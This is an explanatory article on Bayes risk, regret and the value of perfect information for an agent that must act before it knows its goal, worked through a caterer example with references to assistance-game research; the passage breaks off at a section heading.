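# Bayes risk and expected reward when an agent must act before it knows its goal

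## Acting before the goal is known

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose when it lacks some of the relevant facts. In most textbook problems, the agent knows what it wants but is unsure about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a mushroom is poisonous. But an agent can also know the world quite well and be unsure what it is trying to achieve. For example, a student picks her school subjects before she has settled on a career, and an office assistant starts preparing a file before the manager has explained what it is for.

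When an agent must act before it knows its goal, Bayesian decision theory assigns a probability to each possible goal and ranks the available acts by how well they do on average. Statisticians usually work with losses, where smaller is better, and call the average loss the Bayes risk. If the loss is the negative of the reward, the act with the lowest Bayes risk also has the highest expected reward.

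### The caterer's problem

A caterer has to buy supplies today for a client who will tell her only later what the event is. She gives probability 0.5 to a dinner, 0.3 to a reception and 0.2 to a children's party. She is choosing among four shopping lists, and the table shows how good each would be for each event.

| Shopping list | Dinner (0.5) | Reception (0.3) | Children's party (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
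| A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Buying a particular list is an *act*, written a. The *goal*, written θ, is the unknown that determines how to judge the act; here it has three possible values, one per column. The *reward* R(a, θ) is the number in the cell, so R(B, reception) is 6, and each column is one reward function. A goal can be any information that encodes the task, not just a target that somebody wants to hit. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training assistants that do not know their user's aim, defines θ this way and gives the example of the set of tests that a piece of software should pass.

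List A is best for a dinner, B for a reception and C for a children's party. List D is never the best, but it earns 4 under every goal. For any two lists, each beats the other under some goal, so the caterer cannot eliminate any of them without a rule for weighing the payoffs under different goals against each other.

Under the Bayesian rule, an action's expected reward is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. In *Decision Problems*, Dimitrakakis (2014) gives the example of someone leaving for work with a 20% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 0 in either weather. Leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so its expected reward is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, and taking the umbrella is the better choice. The course text *Modelling Rational Agents* points out that "expected" is a slightly misleading word, because −1.2 is a weighted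 average that nobody who leaves the umbrella at home will ever receive.

The figures 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the caterer's *prior*, the probabilities she gives to the goals before she has any evidence about them. Suppose that the client now remarks that no children will be coming. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior* by multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of the remark under that goal, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

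p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(x | θ′) p(θ′), where x is the evidence and the sum runs over all goals θ′.

If clients never make the remark before a children's party, and are equally likely to make it before a dinner or a reception, the posterior is 0.625 for a dinner, 0.375 for a reception and 0 for the party. If clients planning a dinner make it twice as often as clients planning a reception, the posterior is about 0.77 for a dinner and 0.23 for a reception. So the caterer needs to estimate how clients talk as well as what they want.

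### An unknown goal as one more hidden variable

*Modelling Rational Agents* opens with a standard case of ordinary uncertainty about the world, which can be compared with uncertainty about the goal. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. The rescuer knows her goal but not where the miners are, so she has to choose based on the information she has.

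The caterer is in the same position with respect to the event. Her table has the same form as the miners' table, with acts in the rows, possibilities in the columns and a number in every cell. The arithmetic is the same whether a column stands for a location or a purpose. The event also seems to be a fact about the world, since it is a fact about the client's plans, which is why the formal treatment carries over so easily.

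Uncertainty about the goal still differs from uncertainty about the world in two ways that matter in practice. First, an agent that is unsure how the world works can often find out by acting and watching what happens. The caterer, however, could cook and taste every dish on list A without learning whether the client wants a dinner; she needs evidence that depends on the client's purpose. Second, one person with one set of wants fills in every cell of the umbrella table, whereas rating list A at a dinner (10) slightly above list C at a children's party (9) requires comparing success at one purpose with success at another, and that comparison must be justified separately.

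The usual model for a series of choices is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation the agent can reach. If the caterer's only action is a single purchase, her policy is just a choice of list.

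An unknown goal θ can be added to this model as part of the state. It is drawn from the prior at the start, stays fixed, and is hidden from the agent. A model whose state is partly hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this approach for agents that learn by trial and error. Most of the work it covers treats the transition probabilities as unknown and the reward function as given, on the grounds that designers can usually specify the reward from their knowledge of the domain. If the reward is also uncertain, its parameters are added to the hidden part of the state. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models an assistant that advises another agent without knowing that agent's reward function or biases. The assistant starts with a prior over each and updates both from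 how the agent responds.

Since the agent cannot see θ, it has to act on what it has observed so far. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that, for a single choice, an agent can keep only the posterior, discard the raw observation, and still maximise expected utility. Adding θ to the model is easy, but it can make the problem much harder to solve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) notes that efficient methods exist for ordinary Markov decision processes, whereas solving POMDPs in general is PSPACE-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

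A large literature on "goal-conditioned" problems uses very similar notation for a different situation, in which the agent knows its goal when it acts. In the definition in *A tale of two goals* (2025), each episode begins with a selected starting state and goal, and the agent observes both at every step. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), on robot control, likewise adds a fixed goal to the state and averages performance over a distribution of goals. That distribution is a prior, so the quantity to maximise looks much the same as the caterer's. But the robot's policy takes the state and the goal as input, whereas the assistant's policy in Laidlaw and colleagues takes only the history of states and actions.

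A count of the caterer's options shows how much this changes. If the client told her the event before she went shopping, a policy would assign one of four lists to each of three events, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to do that. Without the information she can use only the four policies that buy the same list every time. Writing p(θ) for the prior, the most that the informed caterer can expect is

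Σ p(θ) maxₐ R(a, θ),

where she picks the best act separately for each goal, while the uninformed caterer can expect at most

maxₐ Σ p(θ) R(a, θ),

where a single act has to serve for all of them. The first quantity can never be smaller than the second, because the four constant policies are among the 64. Dimitrakakis makes the same observation about evidence in general: an agent that may respond to an observation can always ignore it, so its best policy is at least as good as the best fixed choice.

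### When the agent learns the goal

An agent may know its goal from the start, learn it at some later point, or never learn it, and the right choice depends on when it learns the goal.

In the simplest case, **the agent learns the goal only after its last choice**. The caterer buys the items on a list and cannot change her purchase. The client then calls, which determines how well she did but comes too late to affect what she buys. Her prior is her only information about the goal when she chooses, and the table above contains everything relevant to her decision.

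In other cases **the agent learns the goal between choices**. Suppose the client calls after the shopping and before the cooking, with the shops still open. The purchase now matters partly for what it lets the caterer do next, and the table must also show which changes she can still make and what they cost. Turner and colleagues study this timing in what they call a delayed specification game. The true reward function is drawn from a prior, and a human who knows it discloses it in full at a random time step. Until then the agent cannot learn anything more about it, and nothing the agent does affects when the disclosure comes. Their examples are similar to the caterer's. A restaurant with no customers yet should prepare for a range of likely orders, and a driver between fares does well to wait where he can quickly reach a range of likely passengers.

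Once the human has disclosed the reward function, the agent faces an ordinary problem with a known goal, so the only difficulty is deciding how to act before then. If disclosure is certain to come at the first step, the agent never uses its plan for acting without knowing the reward function, so all such plans are equally good. As the expected time of disclosure approaches infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.

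Finally, **the agent may learn the goal gradually**. The client asks whether the caterer owns any high chairs, or mentions speeches. Each remark shifts the probabilities, though they may never settle on one goal, and the caterer acts on the posterior she has at the time. Much of the recent work on this case concerns *assistance games*, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first at each step, and the robot updates its posterior over goals before it replies. The update depends on the human's whole policy, not just the observed move, for the same reason that the caterer had to ask how often people planning a dinner mention children.

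Laidlaw and colleagues built a large example in Minecraft, a video game, where an assistant helps a human player build a house without seeing the plan. The plan is one of roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals; earlier studies had used fewer than 20. The assistant can do useful work long before it is sure of the plan, since digging out a foundation requires much less knowledge of the house than adding the final decorations. With a simulated human, their best-known comparison method, a standard learning algorithm with a memory for past observations, produced an assistant that built essentially none of the house. They think noise was the main cause. An action that helps on average, given what the assistant knows, will sometimes be wrong for the actual house and earn a negative reward, so early in training the assistant mostly learned to build little or nothing. Their own method separates predicting the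 goal from acting on the prediction. Its assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. These figures come from one simulated human in one game, but they show that an agent can act usefully when the range of possible goals is very wide.

The boundaries between these timings are not sharp. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a small grid-world example in which an agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two reward functions, one for a future banker and one for a future doctor. The agent can walk to a parent and ask which is correct, or go straight for the banker's money or the doctor's stethoscope. Every turn reduces its reward by 0.1 under either function. The answer arrives all at once, as in a delayed specification game, but the agent decides whether and when to get it, and the turns it spends doing so lower its reward.

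### Origins

The framework grew out of statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) held that a decision problem arises when someone must choose among several decisions and which one is preferable depends on an unknown probability distribution. He assigned a loss to each pairing of a decision with a possible distribution, and judged a decision rule by its expected loss, including the cost of gathering data. In one of his examples, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting only a sample. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald used priors as a mathematical convenience and denied that his theory assumed they exist; where no prior was available, he thought it reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss.

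Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group, restated such problems in everyday terms, as acts, states and consequences, with the umbrella as his first example. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he argued that a reasonable person always has probabilities for the unknown states, and that her choices reveal them. On this view the caterer's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are her own degrees of belief, and she needs no record of past events to justify them. Howard Raiffa came to the subject through Wald's books, and Raiffa (2007) recalls that reading Savage convinced him that classical statistics was the wrong approach to decisions. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to develop techniques for applying utilities and personal probabilities to practical sampling problems, such as how much data is worth paying for before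 a decision.

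## Defining loss, risk and Bayes risk

Wald judged decisions by their losses, whereas the caterer's table contains rewards. A *loss function* L(θ, a) gives a number for how bad act a is if the goal is θ. Losses can be negative, and a negative loss is a gain, as van Rooyen notes in *On Experiments* (2025). The simplest way to turn a reward into a loss, which Dimitrakakis uses, is to change its sign:

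L(θ, a) = −R(a, θ).

This is the *expected-reward loss*. Under it, buying list A has a loss of −10 if the event is a dinner and 0 if it is a children's party.

The word "expected" is needed because chance can affect the outcome even when the goal is fixed. Suppose list A depends on a fish delivery and is worth 12 if the fish is fresh and 2 if it isn't. If the fish is fresh with probability 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, the number in the caterer's table. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding number is the total reward a policy earns under one goal, averaged over the random transitions.

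Each act has a row of losses, one per goal. For example, List B has losses of −8, −6 and 0. Van Rooyen calls such a row a loss profile and points out that the loss function alone does not determine how the agent should act. To rank the acts, the agent has to reduce each row to a single number.

### Averaging over the evidence and then over the goals

Suppose that clients planning a dinner or a reception mention half the time that no children will be coming, and that clients planning a children's party never do. Before she shops, the caterer either hears this remark or hears nothing. A *decision rule* δ assigns an act to each possible observation x. One rule is to buy list B if she hears the remark and list C otherwise.

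The *risk function* of a rule is its expected loss for one fixed goal, averaged over the evidence that the agent might see under that goal:

risk(θ, δ) = Σₓ p(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)), where the sum runs over the possible observations.

For the caterer's rule, the calculation goes as follows.

| Event | Chance of the remark | Expected reward of the rule | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | −6.5 |
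| Reception | 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Children's party | 0 | 9 | −9 |

We have not used the prior so far, and each rule still has a separate risk for each goal. The rule "always buy list A" has risks of −10, −1 and 0, so it does better than the caterer's rule at a dinner and worse at the other events.

The *Bayes risk* of a rule is its risk function averaged over the prior:

Bayes risk of δ = Σ p(θ) risk(θ, δ), where the sum runs over the goals.

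The caterer's rule has a Bayes risk of −(0.5 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 9) = −6.4. With two possible observations and four lists, she can choose from 4 × 4 = 16 rules. The lowest Bayes risk among these rules is the *minimum Bayes risk*.

If the caterer learns the event only after her last choice and gets no evidence before then, a rule is just a choice of list. There is nothing to average over within a goal, so the risk of a list under each goal equals its loss. The Bayes risk of list B is then −(0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) = −5.8, which is minus its expected reward. The definitions reduce to multiplying each row of the table by the prior.

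### Choosing the best act for each observation separately

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, describe the risk function as the expected loss for someone who knows the true state of nature but not which data will turn up. In practice, an agent such as the caterer has seen the data and does not know the state of nature. She can wait for the evidence, update her prior to a posterior, and buy the list with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. This always gives a rule with the minimum Bayes risk.

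The proof swaps the order of two sums. Multiplying the prior probability of a goal by the probability of an observation under that goal gives the same result as multiplying the overall probability of the observation by the posterior probability of the goal: p(θ) p(x | θ) = p(x) p(θ | x). So

Bayes risk of δ = Σ p(θ) [Σₓ p(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))] = Σₓ p(x) [Σ p(θ | x) L(θ, δ(x))].

The last bracket is the posterior expected loss of the act that the rule picks after observation x. The agent's choice after each observation affects only that observation's bracket. Since the weights p(x) are never negative, minimizing each bracket also minimizes the total. When the goals or observations form a continuum, the sums become integrals, and Dimitrakakis proves that we can still swap their order if the utilities are bounded or never negative.

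The caterer hears the remark with probability 0.4. As before, her posterior is then 0.625 for a dinner, 0.375 for a reception and 0 for a party. Silence is also evidence, since it makes a party more likely: her posterior becomes about 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. The expected rewards of the four lists under each posterior are:

| Observation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark (probability 0.4) | 6.63 | 7.25 | 4.25 | 4 |
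| Silence (probability 0.6) | 4.42 | 4.83 | 5.83 | 4 |

List B is best after the remark and list C is best after silence. Choosing them this way gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 7.25 + 0.6 × 5.83 = 6.4, the same as before. The example rule above therefore has the lowest Bayes risk of all 16 rules.

An act that minimises expected loss under the agent's current probabilities is called a *Bayes act*. Dimitrakakis notes that the agent does not need to specify the decision function completely before seeing the data. If the caterer could ask the client ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 possible sets of answers and 4¹⁰²⁴ decision rules. Instead of writing out these rules, she can wait for the answers and then find a Bayes act by comparing only four lists.

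Choosing an act at random does not help either. Van Rooyen's definition of a decision rule allows this, with probabilities that depend on the evidence, but the expected reward of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected rewards of the acts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Simeone makes this argument for a general policy. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities that the policy gives to the acts, so some deterministic policy is always among the best.

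### Several quantities called "Bayes risk"

Papers differ in what they mean by "risk" and "Bayes risk". In *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026), every decision rule has a Bayes risk, and the lowest one is the "optimal" Bayes risk. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2027) uses "Bayes risk" for the expected loss of the best act under the current posterior, which is already a minimum. Dimitrakakis uses plain "risk" for the expected loss of an act over the unknown. This is an average over goals, whereas the risk function averages only over evidence. The table lists these usages, with the caterer's expected-reward losses as examples.

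| Quantity | Names in use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of a rule for one fixed goal | risk (van Rooyen; Snell and Griffiths) | −6.5 for "B after the remark, otherwise C" at a dinner |
| Expected loss of an act under the agent's probabilities | risk (Dimitrakakis); posterior risk, if there is evidence (Snell and Griffiths) | −4.25 for list C after the remark |
| Expected loss of a rule over evidence and goals | Bayesian risk (van Rooyen); integrated risk (Snell and Griffiths); Bayes risk (*Optimal Regret Exponents*) | −5.2 for "always buy C" |
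| Lowest value of that quantity for any rule | minimum Bayesian risk (van Rooyen); optimal Bayes risk (*Optimal Regret Exponents*) | −6.4 |
| Lowest expected loss of any act, given what the agent has observed | Bayes risk (Tuisov) | −7.25 after the remark |

Van Rooyen also mentions "Bayes risk" as a name for the quantity in the last row, though he prefers to call it an entropy. The quantities in the last two rows are equal when the agent has no evidence, which is probably one reason the double usage has survived.

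### Regret leads to the same choice

The expected-reward loss has an awkward feature: a perfect choice has a different loss under each goal. If the event is a reception, the caterer cannot do better than a loss of −6, while at a dinner a loss of −6 would be a poor result. *Regret* removes this difference by comparing each act with the best act for the same goal:

regret(θ, a) = maxₐ′ R(a′, θ) − R(a, θ).

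The best available rewards are 10 for a dinner, 6 for a reception and 9 for a children's party. Subtracting each list's rewards from these numbers gives the following table.

| Shopping list | Regret: dinner | Regret: reception | Regret: party | Expected regret | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

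In every row, the last two numbers add up to 8.6. List B therefore has both the lowest expected regret and the highest expected reward. This holds for any rewards and any prior, because taking the average of the definition gives

Σ p(θ) regret(θ, a) = Σ p(θ) maxₐ′ R(a′, θ) − Σ p(θ) R(a, θ).

The first sum on the right does not contain the act a, so for the caterer it is 8.6 whatever she buys. Expected regret is this constant minus expected reward, so the act that minimises expected regret also maximises expected reward. The two Bayes risks differ by the same constant, since the Bayes risk under the expected-reward loss is minus the expected reward.

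The argument works for decision rules as well as single acts. The best reward available under a goal does not depend on what the agent observes, so averaging over the evidence leaves it unchanged. The rule "B after the remark, otherwise C" earns 6.4 on average, so its expected regret is 8.6 − 6.4 = 2.2. *Optimal Regret Exponents* uses this to show that a loss and its regret version have the same optimal decision rules. More generally, adding any quantity that depends only on the goal to an agent's losses does not change its choice.

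The proof assumes that the agent's act does not influence the goal. Suppose instead that the client is undecided and the shopping sways her. If the caterer buys list B, the client will certainly hold a reception. If the caterer buys list A, the client will hold a dinner with probability 0.7 and a children's party with probability 0.3. List A then has an expected reward of 7 and an expected regret of 2.7, while list B has a reward of 6 and no regret. The two losses now rank the lists differently, because the caterer can lower her regret by steering the client towards an event at which little can be gained.

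Although regret and expected reward recommend the same act, regret is useful because its lowest possible value is always zero, so it measures only the loss that comes from not knowing the goal. *Optimal Regret Exponents* studies how quickly the lowest expected regret shrinks as an agent collects more observations, assuming that each state of the world produces a different distribution of observations. With enough such observations, the caterer's expected regret would approach 0, whereas her expected-reward loss would approach −8.6, which depends more on the menu and the prior than on her skill in choosing.

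### The value of perfect information

A caterer who learned the event before shopping would buy the best list for it, and on average she would earn 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.6. Without this knowledge she can expect at most 5.8. The difference of 2.8 is the *value of perfect information*:

value of perfect information = Σ p(θ) maxₐ R(a, θ) − maxₐ Σ p(θ) R(a, θ).

It is the most reward she should give up to learn the event before she acts. It also equals the minimum expected regret in the table above, because the regret of the best act is what she loses by not knowing the goal. The children's party contributes the most, even though it is the least likely event. With list B, she loses 9 at a children's party and 2 at a dinner, or 1.8 and 1.0 when weighted by probability.

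Minimum expected regret equals the value of perfect information, which also explains some of the confusion over names. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) traces the "expected value of perfect information" to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book and notes that machine-learning researchers call the same quantity regret. A textbook in Spanish, *Monografía de Estadística Bayesiana* (2023), calls the regret of an act its "opportunity loss". It introduces the idea because, under certain conditions, the expected opportunity loss of the act that is best without data is an upper limit on what any further data could add. For example, the client's remark raised the caterer's expected reward by 0.6, and no evidence could raise it by more than 2.8.

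The value of perfect information is never negative, as the count of the caterer's policies showed. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) derives this another way, from the convexity of the best attainable reward. The expected reward of a fixed list is linear in its rewards, so replacing uncertain rewards with their averages does not change it. The reward of the *best* list is a maximum of such linear functions, and by Jensen's inequality, averaging before taking the maximum can lower the result but never raise it. For a caterer with a finite table, averaging before and after taking the maximum gives the same result only when a single list is best, or tied for best, for every event with positive probability. An agent can therefore be unsure of its goal and still gain nothing from learning it, if the same act is best for every possible goal.

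*Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* explains the value of information when goals call for different acts. It uses the covariance between the payoffs and the choice an informed agent would make, which measures how strongly the choice follows the payoffs. The informed caterer buys lists A, B and C with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each for the matching event, and earns 8.6. A caterer who buys the lists with the same frequencies but regardless of the event earns 0.5 × 5.3 + 0.3 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 5.43. The difference, 3.17, is the covariance, and the paper proves that the value of perfect information lies between zero and this number. Here the value is only 2.8, because an uninformed caterer can buy list B every time, which earns 0.37 more than buying at random with those frequencies.

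The paper also gives an exact formula, which adds up the covariance as the uncertainty grows from zero to its actual size. To apply it to the caterer, we shrink each list's rewards towards their average, leaving them at a fraction s of their actual distance from it.

- For s below 0.0625, list B is the best for every event, so the informed choice never changes and the covariance is 0.
- For s between 0.0625 and 0.2, the informed caterer switches to list C for a children's party. The covariance between her choices and the actual rewards is 1.92.
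- For s above 0.2, she also switches to list A for a dinner, and the covariance is 3.17.

Weighting each covariance by the length of its interval gives 0.1375 × 1.92 + 0.8 × 3.17 = 2.8, which is the value of perfect information. The calculation shows that an agent gains nothing from knowing about differences between goals that are too small to change the best act.

### An upper limit from information theory

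Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a general limit on the value of perfect information by studying a statistical problem. A data analyst who tries many analyses and reports the most striking result will tend to report a number that is too high, because she selected it for being high. The informed caterer's 8.6 is high for a similar reason, since she picks each list precisely when it does well. Her lists correspond to the analyses, and the unknown goal to the random data.

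Let a* be the act that is best for the actual goal. The agent does not know a*, and its uncertainty about it has an *entropy* H(a*) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a), where q(a) is the probability that a is the best act. The entropy is 0 if one act is certain to be the best, and ln m if m acts are equally likely to be the best. Suppose also that the reward of each act varies around its mean no more wildly than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (The technical term is "σ-sub-Gaussian".) Then Russo and Zou's result implies that

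value of perfect information ≤ σ √(2 H(a*)).

Their proof considers how much an act's expected reward rises when the agent learns that the act is the best. If the agent learns that list A is best, it knows that the event is a dinner, and the expected reward of list A jumps by 4.7, from 5.3 to 10. The jumps for lists B and C are 0.2 and 3.8. Weighted by the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three jumps average 3.17, which is the covariance from the previous calculation and therefore at least as large as the value of perfect information. A big jump is possible only if learning that the act is best changes the probabilities of its rewards a lot. A jump of Δ requires a change of at least Δ²/(2σ²), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average change cannot exceed the entropy of a*, so the average squared jump is at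 most 2σ²H(a*), and the average jump is at most the square root of that.

For the caterer, the limit is correct but loose. Her rewards lie between 0 and 10, which allows σ = 5, and the entropy is about 1.03, so the limit is about 7.2, while the true value of perfect information is 2.8. Using regrets in place of rewards leaves the true value unchanged but lowers the limit to about 6.5, because the regrets lie between 0 and 9, which allows σ = 4.5. Tuisov proves a closely related limit on the value of any observation, based on the largest possible loss, and it gives the same 6.5 here.

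The result is more useful when there are many acts. If the rewards of m acts are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the limit is σ√(2 ln m), and Russo and Zou note that the true value approaches it as m grows. Going from a thousand acts to a million raises the limit only from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. The number of goals affects the limit only through the acts they call for. If the caterer divided dinners into those starting at seven and those starting at eight, but would buy list A for both, her entropy would stay the same.

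High entropy does not guarantee that information is valuable. If every list came within 0.01 of the best one for every event, the caterer could be just as unsure about which list was best, but finding out would be worth at most 0.01. Tuisov constructs a case in which an agent can learn the result of either a fair coin or a biased one. The fair coin carries more information, but predicting it wrongly causes almost no loss, so an agent that maximizes information picks the less useful coin. He shows that shrinking this loss can make the information-seeking choice worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the better one.

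Entropy equals the value of perfect information for one particular task. Suppose the client asks the caterer for a probability for each event, then penalises her by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. The caterer minimises her expected loss by reporting her actual beliefs, and this minimum is the entropy, 1.03. If she knew the event, she would give it probability 1 and lose nothing, so the value of perfect information is also 1.03. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this connection to Lindley, who used Shannon's information theory to measure how informative an experiment is, and to DeGroot, who generalised entropy to arbitrary loss functions. In DeGroot's approach, each decision problem has its own measure of uncertainty, which is the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve.

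### Losses that change the answer

The same act minimizes Bayes risk under expected-reward loss and under regret, because the two losses differ only by a quantity that depends only on the goal. A different act can be optimal under other losses that look reasonable.

Suppose the client asks the caterer to guess the event and cares only whether the guess is right. The *0-1 loss* is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss of a guess is then 1 minus the probability that it is right, so the best guess is the most probable goal. For the caterer this is a dinner, with an expected loss of 0.5. But if she then shopped as though a dinner were certain, she would buy list A, which has an expected reward of 5.3, 0.5 less than that of list B.

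The 0-1 loss leads to list A because it weights all mistakes equally. List B falls only 2 short of the best list for a dinner, whereas list A falls 5 short at a reception. Acting on the most likely goal is harmless if that goal is likely enough. If the caterer raises the probability of a dinner and keeps the probabilities of a reception and a party in a 3 to 2 ratio, list A becomes the best choice once the probability of a dinner passes 0.6. But with very many possible goals, such as the house plans in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, even the most likely goal may have a tiny probability, and an agent that acts on it may be ignoring nearly everything it knows.

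Guessing the most likely goal also gives results that depend on how the agent happens to divide up the possibilities. Suppose again that the caterer distinguishes dinners at seven from dinners at eight, and gives each a probability of 0.25. A reception, at 0.3, is now the most likely single event, so a caterer who shops for the most likely event would switch from list A to list B, even though nothing relevant to the purchase has changed. Expected reward stays the same, because the two kinds of dinner have the same rewards and their probabilities still add up to 0.5.

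Which loss is appropriate depends on what the agent will use its answer for. Dimitrakakis illustrates this with an election forecast. A forecaster who wants reasonable estimates for every party can use the squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual vote shares. A forecaster who only wants to name the winner can use a loss that depends only on whether the predicted party wins. When the unknown is a single number, its mean minimizes the expected squared error, because the derivative of that error with respect to the guess d is 2d minus twice the mean, which is zero when d equals the mean. The median minimizes the expected absolute error. The same probabilities can therefore have different Bayes acts, depending on the loss.

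Squaring the regret can also change the choice. Someone might square it because she thinks one large disappointment is worse than several small ones. The next table compares expected squared regret with expected regret and with the probability that a list is not the best, which is the expected 0-1 loss on lists.

| Shopping list | Expected regret | Probability of not being the best | Expected squared regret |
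|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.7 | 18.2 |
| C | 3.4 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| D | 4.6 | 1.0 | 24.2 |

Each column has its lowest value in a different row. List C has a higher average regret than list B, but it has the lowest expected squared regret because its regrets vary less. The expected square is the square of the mean plus the variance, which is 7.84 + 10.36 = 18.20 for list B and 11.56 + 3.64 = 15.20 for list C. Raising regret to higher powers gives more weight to the largest regret, and in the limit the criterion becomes minimax regret.

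The earlier proof does not extend to squared regret. Squaring the difference between the best available reward and the reward obtained produces a term that multiplies the two, so the best available reward no longer drops out as a constant and can affect how two acts compare. For example, suppose a fifth list becomes available, worth 10 at a reception and 0 at the other events. Its expected reward is 3, lower than that of any other list. The expected regret of each original list rises by 1.2, and list B remains the best. But the expected squared regret rises from 18.2 to 23.0 for list B and from 15.2 to 27.2 for list C, and it is 66.2 for the new list. A caterer who minimises expected squared regret would therefore switch from list C to list B when the new list became available, even though she would not buy the new list.

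## Choosing the prior and putting rewards on one scale

The caterer's probabilities and rewards are both estimates, and fairly small changes to either would change her choice. List C earns 3 less than list B at a dinner or a reception and 9 more at a children's party. If the party has probability q, list C's expected reward exceeds list B's by 9q − 3(1 − q) = 12q − 3. She estimates q at 0.2, but list C overtakes list B once q exceeds 0.25, however she divides the remaining probability between the other two events.

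### Where a prior over goals comes from

The most direct source for the prior is a record of past goals. Suppose the caterer's last 50 clients held 25 dinners, 15 receptions and 10 children's parties, which gives her prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The standard error of the share of parties is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 0.057, so the true share could plausibly be above 0.25. With 500 clients, the standard error would be about 0.018. She also has to decide which past clients resemble this one. If most of the parties took place in the summer and it is now November, she shouldn't use the overall share.

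When records show how people behaved but not what their goals were, the prior has to be inferred using a model of how people with each goal behave, and its accuracy depends on that model. Suppose the caterer knows that 40% of past clients remarked that no children would be coming. If the remark has the same chances as before (0.5 for a dinner or a reception, 0 for a party), then 80% of them were planning a dinner or a reception and 20% a party. But if the chance of the remark is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the same 40% implies that only 11% were planning a party.

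Without records, the caterer has to use her judgement. A traditional way to express it as a probability is to ask which bets she would accept. If she would pay up to €20 for a ticket that pays €100 if the event is a party, her probability for a party seems to be 0.2. This assumes that money is worth the same to her whatever the event. If a euro is worth twice as much to her when she is catering a party, she would pay up to €33 for the ticket with the same beliefs.

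A caterer who feels she has no information may want to treat every goal as equally likely. This is the *principle of indifference*, and the probabilities it gives depend on how she lists the goals.

| Goals treated as equally likely | Dinner | Reception | Party | Best list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, reception, party | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | C |
| Two kinds of dinner, two kinds of reception, party | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | B |
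| Three kinds of dinner, reception, party | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | A |

All three divisions describe the same events, and the caterer has no reason to prefer one. She could instead skip the list of goals and spread probability over all possible utility functions on a fixed set of options. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015), a paper on voting theory, proves that only one Riemannian metric (a way of measuring distance on a curved space) respects the natural symmetries of the space of utility functions, and uses it to define a uniform distribution. This removes the arbitrary division but doesn't help the caterer much, because a distribution that treats all options alike gives each option the same expected reward. She would still need evidence about the client to prefer one.

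Good evidence makes the choice of prior less important. Suppose the client asks about high chairs, and clients planning a party are nine times as likely to ask this as other clients. The question multiplies the odds of a party by nine. Anyone who initially gave a party a probability above about 3.6% should now prefer list C to list B, so people with quite different priors would agree. But no evidence can raise a prior of exactly 0.

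### Why rewards need a common unit

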